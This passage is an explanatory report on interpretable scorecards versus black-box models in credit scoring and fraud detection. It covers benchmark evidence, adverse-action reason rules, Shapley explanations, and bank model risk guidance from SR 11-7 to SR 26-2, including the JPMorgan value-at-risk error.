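Cynthia Rudin, a member of the Duke team, draws a much wider conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of missed payments. She says that when such data is well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

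Rudin's best argument is that interpretability helps people improve a model while they build it. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But interpretable results exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing them improved performance significantly. A contest with a fixed dataset can't measure that benefit. However, the example comes from her own work, and a team with a black box can also find bad data if it looks hard enough.

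Skeptric accepts that simple models can do well when the features are good, but thinks Rudin overstates how often they match black boxes. Black boxes nearly always play a key part in winning entries to machine-learning competitions. Most of the evidence Rudin cites is her own, and Skeptric didn't know how strong its rival models were. Their practical advice is similar, since both would have a team try several methods and use the simplest if they perform about equally.

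Larger benchmarks can now address the complaint about weak rivals. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks on tables of data. They tuned each model carefully, often with help from its developers. They ranked the models using Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on 91% of datasets.

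The most relevant interpretable entry is the explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each input, plus some for pairs of inputs, and adds them up, so a person can see what each curve contributes. An October 2026 copy of the ranking published by Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, gives its ratings on the 38 datasets for predicting a category, such as default or no default. The last column gives how much lower, on average, the best model's error was on each dataset.

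| Model | Can a person follow it? | Elo rating | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,920 | 97% | 6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 64% | 19% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Mostly | 1,302 | n/a | 22% |
| Linear model | Yes | 1,070 | 21% | 32% |

If boosted trees were still the best black boxes, the evidence would support Rudin's claim fairly well. CatBoost beats the explainable boosting machine more often than not, but both trail the best model by about the same amount. Linear models do clearly worse, even with tuning.

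Kumo-Tabular is much harder to reconcile with her claim. It is a tabular foundation model, trained in advance on many other tables so that it can make predictions on a new one without further training. Such models now dominate the ranking, and they are difficult to interpret. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some interpretable structure inside an earlier model of this kind, but nothing an auditor could use like a scorecard. The statement in Rudin's slides that most methods are equally accurate on tabular data, "including sparse models", is therefore too strong for the field in late 2026.

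The gap is wider still when the task is to predict an amount rather than a category. On TabArena's 13 datasets for such tasks, CatBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine 89% of the time. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models can lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, although they remain competitive on tables in general, particularly small ones.

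These averages may not hold for a lender's own data. TabArena leaves out data that changes over time, but a lender has to predict future defaults from past ones. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets, some of which test this kind of prediction. When predicting categories on BeyondArena, Kumo-Tabular's lead over CatBoost falls from 520 points to 236, so its expected share of wins drops from 95% to 80%. Changes over time may not be the reason for the drop, because BeyondArena also has more large datasets.

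On some tasks, a complex model predicts almost no better than an explainable one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models. The explainable model scored 0.843, while CatBoost and a tabular foundation model called TabICL each scored 0.844. The explainable model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, and TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The FICO data looks similar, since very different models all stopped near 74%, but nobody can know whether a new dataset is like this without trying a strong black box on it.

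It also matters which interpretable model a team tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen of them on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict an amount, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. Models designed to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train. If Team A's scorecard performs badly, the bank might still get most of the missing accuracy from a better interpretable model.

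### Which parts of a loan file favor Team B

A loan file contains both kinds of data. The scanned tax returns and the owner's description are raw input, much like photographs, and nobody would now try to read them with hand-written rules. The cash-flow ratios are a table of meaningful numbers, on which an interpretable model may do about as well as a black box. Team A's design already treats the two differently, so it gets much of the benefit of modern AI while keeping its steps checkable. Lenders consider cost and law as well as accuracy when they choose a scoring model.

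Team B's strongest argument for better performance is that its model can use information that Team A loses between reading and scoring. Suppose the bakery's owner mentions that a hotel buys 60% of the bakery's bread and will close in March. Team A's ratios look fine because they describe last year, and its scorecard has no points for losing a customer. Team B's model can take the closure into account. Team A could add fields for the largest customer's share of sales, expiring leases, and lawsuits, but it can add fields only for problems that someone has thought of. If many of the bank's bad loans result from details like the hotel's closure, Team B may deserve to win.

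## Credit scoring and fraud detection in finance

Banks faced a choice like the one between Team A and Team B long before language models existed, and they kept auditable models for credit scoring but not for fraud detection. For decades, lenders judged applications with scorecards that a clerk could add up by hand. Card issuers, often part of the same banks, began using neural networks to detect fraud in the early 1990s.

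### How a scorecard reaches a refusal

A scorecard awards points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Suppose Team A's scorecard uses only four facts and has a pass mark of 130. The bakery that wants to borrow $200,000 scores as follows.

| Fact | Points available | The bakery | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow ÷ debt payments | Below 1: 10; 1 to 1.25: 25; 1.25 to 1.5: 40; above 1.5: 55 | 1.1 | 25 |
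| Years in business | Under 2: 10; 2 to 5: 20; over 5: 35 | 10 | 35 |
| Late payments in two years | None: 50; one: 30; more: 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Share of credit limits in use | Under 30%: 45; 30% to 70%: 30; above 70%: 10 | 82% | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **100** |

The bakery is 30 points short, so the bank refuses the loan. A reviewer can check the whole calculation in a minute. If the system had misread the bakery's revenue and put its cash-flow ratio above 1.5, the bakery would have scored exactly 130 and passed, and the reviewer could trace the approval to the cash-flow line.

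The points come from old loans. An analyst records which borrowers repaid and fits a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each range of each fact. For any applicant, the weights add up to the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment. The analyst then rescales them into convenient whole numbers. If every 20 points doubles the odds, and 130 points means odds of 15 to 1, then

*score = 130 + (20 ÷ ln 2) × ln(odds ÷ 15)*

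The bakery's 100 points therefore mean odds of about 5.3 to 1, or a 16% chance of default. At the pass mark, the chance is about 6%. The pass mark is a business decision. If a bad loan costs the bank 15 times what a good one earns, lending breaks even at odds of 15 to 1.

The bank also needs to give the bakery reasons for its decision. One common method compares the bakery's points on each fact with the average for applicants who barely passed, and another compares them with the average for all applicants.

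| Fact | Bakery's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 25 | 38 | 13 | 46 | 21 |
| Years in business | 35 | 24 | None | 24 | None |
| Late payments | 30 | 42 | 12 | 41 | 11 |
| Credit in use | 10 | 28 | 18 | 23 | 13 |

The first method ranks the bakery's excessive use of its available credit as the main reason for the refusal, while the second ranks weak cash flow first. Both methods are legitimate, so the main reason depends on the choice of method, even when anyone can follow the model.

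The owner also can't tell from the reasons exactly what to fix. Cutting credit use below 30% would add 35 points and get the loan approved, but a clean payment record would add only 20, which isn't enough.

### The duty to give reasons

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, whose company is now FICO, sold their first credit scorecard in 1958. Scorecards spread with consumer credit because they were quick, gave the same answer in every branch, and let a manager make lending stricter across the whole company by raising the minimum score. In 1989 the company introduced a general score based on credit bureau records, so lenders no longer needed their own data to use scoring. Small-business versions followed in the 1990s.

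Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to know the reasons. The scorecard was 18 years old by then, so that right can't explain why lenders first chose simple models, though it may help explain why they kept them.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, covers refusals and other "adverse actions", such as cutting a customer's credit limit. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The commentary permits both methods in the table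 above.

Businesses have some of these rights too. Because the bakery's revenue is below $1 million, the bank must either give its reasons or tell the bakery that it can ask for them. A larger company gets written reasons only if it asks in writing.

The law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for refusing an application, but it does not require an interpretable model. Loan officers have always been able to refuse applications on their own judgment if they give their reasons, even though nobody can inspect how they reached the decision. Team B could argue that its memo gives reasons in the same way, but the memo may not contain the ones that drove the recommendation. Team A can take the reasons directly from the points.

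### What happened to the AI circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed this problem in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that the duty applies in full to decisions based on complex algorithms. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* notes that lenders stay responsible for the notices even when a third party supplies the model, which would matter to Team B.

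A second circular, from the CFPB (2023), covered the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms. Lenders may not tick the nearest reason if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused credit, and they may not give a vague one. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, which still included them in mid-2026. The agency withdrew dozens of documents that day, on subjects from medical debt to overdraft fees, so the withdrawal was not a specific decision about AI.

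Lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. Lenders have lost the agency's clearest statement of how the rule applies to black-box models, and they may expect weaker enforcement. A bank that bought a model on that expectation would take a risk, because loans last for years and a later administration could return to the earlier interpretation.

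### Why card issuers chose neural networks

HNC, a San Diego software company, introduced its Falcon fraud-detection system in September 1992. Chase already had neural-network software for card fraud in 1990, but Falcon became by far the best known such system. According to an August 1993 HNC press release, preserved on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993), Falcon ran at card issuers' own sites. It estimated the probability of fraud for each authorization by comparing it with the cardholder's usual purchases and recent fraud trends.

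Buying a $900 television might be normal for one customer and suspicious for another. Rules can capture some of this, for example by flagging any purchase over $500, but they become unwieldy when they have to combine the amount, the shop, the time of day and the customer's habits. A neural network can learn such combinations from past fraud, and it can be retrained when criminals change tactics.

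It needs many examples, however, and a single bank has a limited number. Machine Learning Times says that a small group of banks pooled their data in 1992 so that HNC could train Falcon on all of it. It also says that almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent at the time, but FICO's *Payment Fraud, Then and Now* puts US losses at 18 cents per $100 of transactions in 1992. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 1% rate would have meant losses more than five times as high unless fraudulent purchases were unusually small.

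Card issuers adopted HNC's Falcon fraud detection system quickly. American Banker's undated *Canada Trust Co signs pact to use HNC system* reports that Falcon was monitoring more than 70 million accounts for 24 US issuers. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *HNC Updates Falcon Card Fraud System*. BenefitsPRO's *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001) reports that HNC's products helped screen 85% of US credit card transactions.

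There is better evidence that Falcon sold well than that it reduced fraud. HNC said Falcon cut fraud losses by 20% to 30% compared with other techniques. FICO, which bought HNC in 2002, says US losses had fallen to 5.2 cents per $100 by 2012. That would be a drop of 71% over twenty years, but issuers also introduced other defenses in that time, such as the security codes printed on cards. Both figures come from the seller. Still, card issuers could check the claims against their own losses, and it is hard to believe that so many would have kept paying for a system that didn't help.

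A card issuer can easily check whether a neural network catches more fraud than its old rules. It can run both systems silently on the same purchases, then wait a month or two for customers to dispute the charges they don't recognize. Suppose the issuer handles a million purchases a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and cost it $200 each. The old rules catch 500 of the frauds, and a neural network that raises the same number of alarms catches 600. Switching to the network would save the issuer an extra $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. One day's purchases are enough to rule out luck, because chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 22 frauds.

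Suppose a small-business lender makes 2,000 loans a year and wants to know whether a new model would cut defaults from 5% to 4%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial that split loans between the old and new models would need about 13,500 loans. Making that many would take nearly seven years, and the lender would then have to wait for the last borrowers to repay or default. Comparing the models on past loans is much quicker, but those loans exclude everyone the old model refused.

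Falcon also attached reasons to its network's scores, even though no comparable law required it. Regulation B generally does not count declining a single purchase at the till as an adverse action. But a fraud analyst with a queue of alerts needs to know what to look for. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes the feature that supplied the reasons, called Reason Reporter. The patent on the technology, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* by Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, also covers reason codes. These were post-hoc explanations of a black box, written for the bank's own staff. If a reason was misleading, the analyst could still phone the cardholder and ask about the purchase.

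### Machine learning with limits

Lenders eventually wanted the extra accuracy too. Many turned to boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Without constraints, such a model can learn patterns that a lender would struggle to defend. Suppose only a dozen businesses in a lender's records had four late payments, and by luck they all repaid. The model may then rate a borrower as safer after a fourth late payment.

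A monotonic constraint prevents this. The lender specifies that more late payments may never lower the predicted risk, and the training software rejects any tree split that would break this rule. It also limits later splits in the same branch so that they can't break the rule either. The model adds the trees together, so because the rule holds for every tree, it holds for the whole model.

Nobody can follow the resulting calculation by hand, so the model is still a black box. But the lender can guarantee that an applicant will never score worse for having fewer late payments if everything else is the same. The model loses some accuracy whenever the declared direction is wrong. For example, businesses that use none of their available credit might be slightly riskier than those that use a little, and a model constrained to treat higher use as riskier could not reflect that.

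The lender then needs reasons for each refusal. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a 5% risk of default. Weak cash flow alone would raise it to 9%, heavy credit use alone to 8%, and the two together to 20%. Shapley values divide the 15-point increase between the two factors.

The points assigned to cash flow and credit use depend on which enters the calculation first. If cash flow comes first, it adds 4 points and credit use adds 11. If credit use comes first, it adds 3 and cash flow adds 12. The Shapley value is each input's average over all possible orders, which gives 8 points to cash flow and 7 to credit use. However many inputs there are, their shares always add up to the full difference. On a scorecard the order would make no difference, because the points for one fact never depend on another.

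The method has weaknesses that matter for a refusal letter. As with the scorecard, the shares depend on who counts as a typical applicant. The method can also split one reason's share between columns that measure the same thing. Credit use was the bakery's main reason in the first comparison, with a shortfall of 18. If the model had two columns that both measured credit use, each might get a share of 9, behind cash flow at 13 and late payments at 12. A letter that listed only the top two reasons could then leave out credit use, the most important one.

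In 2022, researchers from Stanford University and FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, tested tools for explaining models that predict whether borrowers will default. The tests covered products from seven technology companies and open-source methods. Some tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a model's decisions, even for complex models. Others did less well, and no single tool was best for every task a lender has to perform. These results are more favorable to black-box lending than the 2022 circular's warning might suggest, but each lender still has to establish that its own tool works on its own model.

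A lender can run a basic version of that check itself by changing the inputs that the tool identifies as reasons for a refusal and seeing whether the predicted risk falls further than when it changes other inputs at random. The check does not measure whether the applicant will understand the reason.

### What European banks use now

The gap between the credit scoring and fraud detection departments has narrowed. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks that use AI. The banks used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection. None let a model keep learning after deployment.

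Large eurozone banks still use AI more commonly for fraud detection than for credit scoring. ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) says that ten of the participants used AI for credit scoring, about 67% of the large eurozone banks that reported doing so in production. The corresponding share for fraud detection, also based on ten participants, was about 26%. These shares imply that around 15 large banks used AI for credit scoring and around 38 for fraud detection.

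For credit, the banks tended to keep their older tools running beside the new ones, at least for a time. They saw this as extra assurance that they could explain decisions while getting more accurate predictions. People made the final decision except on some small retail loans. The banks also reported that AI improved fraud detection, with lower losses and fewer false alarms. But Singh and colleagues add that banks still find it hard to quantify the financial benefits of AI, so even a department with measurable losses does not always measure those benefits.

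No bank in the workshops used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection in 2025, so none had a system like Team B's. For credit scoring, the banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. Their answers were self-reported and the sample was small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalizing from them.

### The UK surveys

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, survey AI use across British finance about every two years. They published the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26, 2026. The third was the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

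| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered in full |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Systems rated high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |

A high-materiality system is a system that a firm considers especially important to its business or customers. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, notes that the number of such systems rose even though their share fell, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. Part of the increase comes from more respondents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) says the regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly.

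Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. Two years earlier, foundation models (large general-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots) made up 17% of uses. The categories differ slightly, but not enough to explain the growth. Firms are much more cautious about what they let these systems decide. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

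Black-box models can spread quickly through a financial firm without taking over its lending decisions. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems in 2026, more than any other area, but that figure counts a tool that summarizes meetings the same as a model that prices mortgages.

In the 2024 survey, boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32% of uses. Among firms using AI, 81% used at least one explainability method, 72% used feature importance, and 64% used Shapley values. Feature importance ranks a model's inputs by their overall influence. That ranking can help a reviewer understand the model, but it can't show why the bank refused a particular bakery.

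Having a method evidently doesn't guarantee that a firm understands its system. Only 34% of firms that used AI or planned to said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partially understood it. The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models. In 2026 the survey reported answers for firms' own systems and third-party systems separately. According to Wraight, 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of their own systems, compared with 24% for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts.

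If the example bank is typical, whether a bank builds or buys a system may affect how well it understands that system as much as the design does. The bank built Team B's loan system, but the system's only model comes from outside. Team A also rents a language model, but it can check that model's figures against the page, and it wrote the scorecard itself.

### Law, feedback and the cost of a mistake

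Lending and fraud detection differ in several ways besides regulation, so regulation alone may not explain why lending stayed auditable while black-box models became dominant in fraud detection.

| | Card fraud | Small-business lending |
|---|---|---|
| When the bank learns the answer | Days to a few months | Often a year or more |
| Cases it turns down | The cardholder can confirm the purchase | It never learns whether the applicant would have repaid |
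| A typical false alarm | A blocked card and a phone call | A sound business without a loan |
| Reasons owed to the customer | Usually none | Specific reasons, at least on request |

Any of these could have produced the same result. Even a lender with no legal duties would have a good reason to prefer a scorecard, because it must rely on the model for a year or two before it knows whether the model works. Until then, being able to read the points partly makes up for the lack of results. A card issuer finds out almost at once whether its fraud model works, so it has less need to be able to read the model.

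Legal duties alone also don't explain why these systems gave reasons. Scorecards came well before the duty to give reasons, and Falcon supplied them without one. The law probably had more influence on how lenders used machine learning. Monotonic constraints and reason codes let a lender use a black box and still give reasons in a refusal letter, which suggests that a duty to explain can lead lenders to add constraints and explanations to a complex model as easily as to choose a simpler one.

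Fraud detection also complicates the hypothesis that auditable systems lose to impressive prototypes. Readable rules lost to a neural network, but card issuers could measure the network's value in their own accounts. As far as HNC's figures can be trusted, the rules lost on merit. A good demonstration could more easily mislead a bank in lending, because the results arrive so late, yet auditable models lasted longest there. Law and habit may have helped them last, as may the fact that they predict about as well as the alternatives on many lending datasets.

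A better test would compare two uses of models with equally slow feedback but different legal duties. Lenders also use models to choose who gets credit offers by mail. They wait just as long to learn whether those customers repay, but when someone hasn't applied, there is no refusal to explain. If the same lenders used much more complex models for mailings than for applications, the duty to give reasons would be a likely cause, though the difference could also arise because a missed offer does less harm than a refused loan. The European workshops and the UK surveys don't report the two uses separately.

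## How model risk management reviews a system

Model risk management checks whether a bank's model works, which the reasons in a customer's refusal letter don't show. Its validators can block a system after its sponsor has promised a launch date. If they use that power, auditable designs may regain some of the support they lost at the demonstration.

For fifteen years, US banks organized this work around the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The two documents describe much the same review but differ in which banks and systems they cover.

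### A scorecard goes through review

Suppose Team A wins the funding and submits its scorecard. The model risk staff first enter it in the inventory, a list of the models the bank uses or is developing, with details such as each model's owner and purpose. An unlisted model gets no review. A good inventory also shows which models depend on the same data, so the staff can see when one bad source would damage several models.

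The bank next rates the model's risk. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. The validators also consider the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. A scorecard that influences $300 million of loans a year deserves much more attention than a model that picks which customers receive a newsletter. The bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and watch for changes. A sponsor in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe a system as a minor aid to loan officers.

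The validators then examine conceptual soundness, which is whether the design makes sense for its purpose. They might ask why the scorecard gives 35 points for more than five years in business, or which old loans the analyst left out. The second question would have exposed the deleted leads at the e-commerce company. The 2026 guidance allows interpretability measures or comparisons with other models when studying the underlying theory is impractical, so it does not rule out a black box.

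Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the validators find 1,000 past loans that the analyst didn't use to build the scorecard, and the scorecard gives each a 6% chance of default. It predicts 60 defaults, but 84 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by only

*√(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 7.5*

The excess of 24 is more than three times that, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation if defaults were independent. But a recession while those loans were outstanding could explain much of the gap, so the validators would want to know when the bank made the loans.

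Approval can come with conditions. If the scorecard overstates the odds of repayment by the same factor everywhere, the bank can raise the pass mark about 10 points, since 20 points doubles the odds. The guidance calls such a correction an overlay. The validators could instead cap the size of the loans or send the model back to be rebuilt.

After approval, the bank monitors the scorecard in case borrowers or the economy change. For example, higher interest rates would raise debt payments and lower many applicants' cash-flow ratios, and the old points might no longer predict default well.

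Team B's system is harder to take through the same stages. It writes a recommendation without a probability, so the validators can't check it as they checked the 6%. They could compare default rates between the past loans it would approve and those it would refuse. But the training data for a 2026 language model may include news reports about a business that failed in 2024, and the model would then be recalling the outcome instead of predicting it. Testing on new applications avoids this problem, but the bank would have to wait a year or more for the results.

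### What effective challenge requires

Both versions of the guidance rely on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Under the 2026 version, it depends on expertise, independence, and organizational standing and influence.

Reviewers need expertise in the type of system they are reviewing. Someone who has validated scorecards for twenty years may not know how to test whether a language model ignores a paragraph on page 40 of a loan file. A bank can hire outside experts, but it remains responsible for overseeing their work.

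Validators are independent when they don't gain from a particular answer. A validator whose bonus depends on the number of loans the bank makes would struggle to stay objective, even in a separate department. Under the 2011 guidance, staff with no stake in the result should generally do the validation, and an independent party should critically review any validation work by the developers. Under the 2026 version, validation is judged by its rigor rather than by the bank's organization chart, though the guidance still warns about conflicts of interest between the staff who build models and those who validate them.

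Standing is probably the hardest to arrange. A validator can be right about every flaw in Team B's system and still be overruled by an executive who has told the board it will be running by the summer. Neither document can give a validator enough influence to prevent that, so the bank has to do it by enforcing approval as a condition of launch and backing validators who say no.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

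In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The traders worked in London for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The bank's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) and a US Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describe how a faulty risk model passed review.

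The model estimated value at risk (VaR), a measure of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the CIO's VaR rose enough to push the bank's total VaR over its $125 million limit. Senior executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the CIO pressed for approval of a new model. The bank's Model Review Group approved it at the end of the month, and the CIO's reported VaR fell by about half.

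The person who developed the model had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers saw that this was error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process. Nobody checked whether it did. The reviewers also required only limited back-testing and didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's. They reasoned that the new model should be more accurate because it was more sophisticated.

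One spreadsheet contained a simple mistake. It was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the two calculations would give

*intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5%*

*actual: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%*

The task force thought the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. It couldn't say by how much, or whether the mistake affected every instrument. In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. In May it returned to the old model and revised the figure to $129 million.

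The losses came from the trades, but the model's lower figure left the traders more room under their limits. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the CIO, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. SR 11-7, which calls for influential challengers, was less than ten months old at the time.

Anyone who opened the right spreadsheet and worked through one example could have found the error. Team A's log would be equally useless if the validators were too rushed to read it.

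### Late reviews, urgent needs and missing code

At JPMorgan, the business was already pressing for the result when the reviewers made their decision. The example bank creates similar pressure by funding a full build before its validators start work. The validators can reduce that pressure by taking part earlier, which fits the 2026 guidance's description of effective challenge as running from development to monitoring. An objection to Team B's design costs little before the build, but the bank may have to write off $2 million if the objection comes afterward.

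A second weakness is the exception that lets a bank use an unvalidated model for urgent business needs. The bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. But the guidance doesn't define urgency or set a deadline for finishing the validation, so a sponsor can create an urgent need by promising customers a launch date. The exception can also be justified, for example when the old scorecard starts approving many bad loans after an economic shock and a half-tested replacement could be safer.

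When a bank buys a model, the vendor may refuse to share the code, data or method. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank should still validate the model, which includes understanding its design and development data. For a frontier language model, the bank is unlikely to see much of the training data. Its validators can run the model several times on each of the bank's own files to see whether the answer changes, and test it again whenever the vendor releases a new version.

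Both teams have this problem because they use a vendor's language model, though Team A's validators can at least check the extracted figures against the file.

Federal regulators are also revising their guidance on dealing with vendors. They announced a new draft on September 11 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and gave the public more time to respond on November 13 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

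### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The replacement gives banks considerably more freedom.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks the Federal Reserve supervised, adjusted for size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | A complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories |
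| Explicitly left out | Methods without quantitative output | Simple arithmetic, rule-based software with no such theory behind it, generative and agentic AI |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should maintain one | Described as common practice |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Banks should make their policies consistent with its expectations | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

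The words "for that alone" in the last row matter because the Federal Reserve adds that supervisors may still act over violations of law, or over unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that lost heavily on an untested scorecard could therefore face supervisory action even if it had broken no rule in SR 26-2. Smaller banks may also find the guidance relevant if they rely on many models or complex ones.

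The older document, SR 11-7, was also called guidance. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. Banks had good reason to treat it as a rule when their examiners did. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking questions under the new version.

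Some of the loosening began earlier. *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes a bulletin in which the regulator said community banks did not have to validate their models every year. The regulator presented this as a correction of earlier misreadings, which suggests that some banks or examiners had been stricter than the guidance required.

With the new document, the OCC also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. National banks no longer have official guidance written for scorecards and now rely on the general principles.

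### Which parts of the loan systems the guidance covers

If the example bank has more than $30 billion in assets, the guidance applies to the two designs very unevenly.

| Part of the system | Inside the 2026 definition? |
|---|---|
| Team A: extracting the figures | No, generative AI |
| Team A: checking figures against the page | No, rule-based software |
| Team A: computing ratios | No, simple arithmetic |
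| Team A: scorecard | Yes, if statistics set the points |
| Team A: drafting the reasons | No, generative AI |
| Team B: the single frontier model | No, generative AI |

Team A's scorecard, the part a person can check by hand, may therefore face formal validation while Team B's whole system falls outside the guidance.

The scorecard's status is debatable. A logistic regression clearly applies statistical theory, but the bank might say that four facts and a few points are not "complex". If loan officers chose the points from experience, without fitting them to old loans, the scorecard might count as rule-based software and also avoid review, which would be a bad reason to prefer guesswork to data.

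The excluded steps can still do damage. The faulty division at JPMorgan was simple arithmetic, like the code that divides cash flow by debt payments. A sensible validator would test that code anyway, because the ratio it produces goes straight into the scorecard, and the quality of a model's inputs affects its risk.

The old guidance, SR 11-7, might not have covered Team B's system. It applied to methods with quantitative output, so it would have covered a language model that estimated the chance of default. It less clearly covered a system that only writes "approve" with a page of reasons. The Federal Reserve said that qualitative approaches outside the definition should still go through a rigorous control process, which in practice left banks less room to skip the review.

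Banks apparently used the old framework for AI. After the change, the president of the American Bankers Association said that banks' AI is often evaluated under that framework (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The exclusion could therefore mean that Team B faces a weaker review than it would have before, at the stage where Team A had most to gain. It is unknown whether this has happened at real banks. A bank's own policy can require a full review of both systems, and a cautious bank may be slower to approve generative AI because no official guidance describes a good review.

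### What still applies to the excluded tools

The agencies' guidance leaves out generative AI, but they say a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Stanley (2026) tells bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that they still have to face the risks, even though the pace of change may make definitive guidance impractical. Banks must also give specific reasons for refusing credit, whichever system they use.

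On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems (OCC, 2026). The framework calls these systems "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that covers what the law used to call artificial intelligence, so it includes ordinary chatbots. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses, and its sixteen components include one on documentation and auditability and one on independent challenge.

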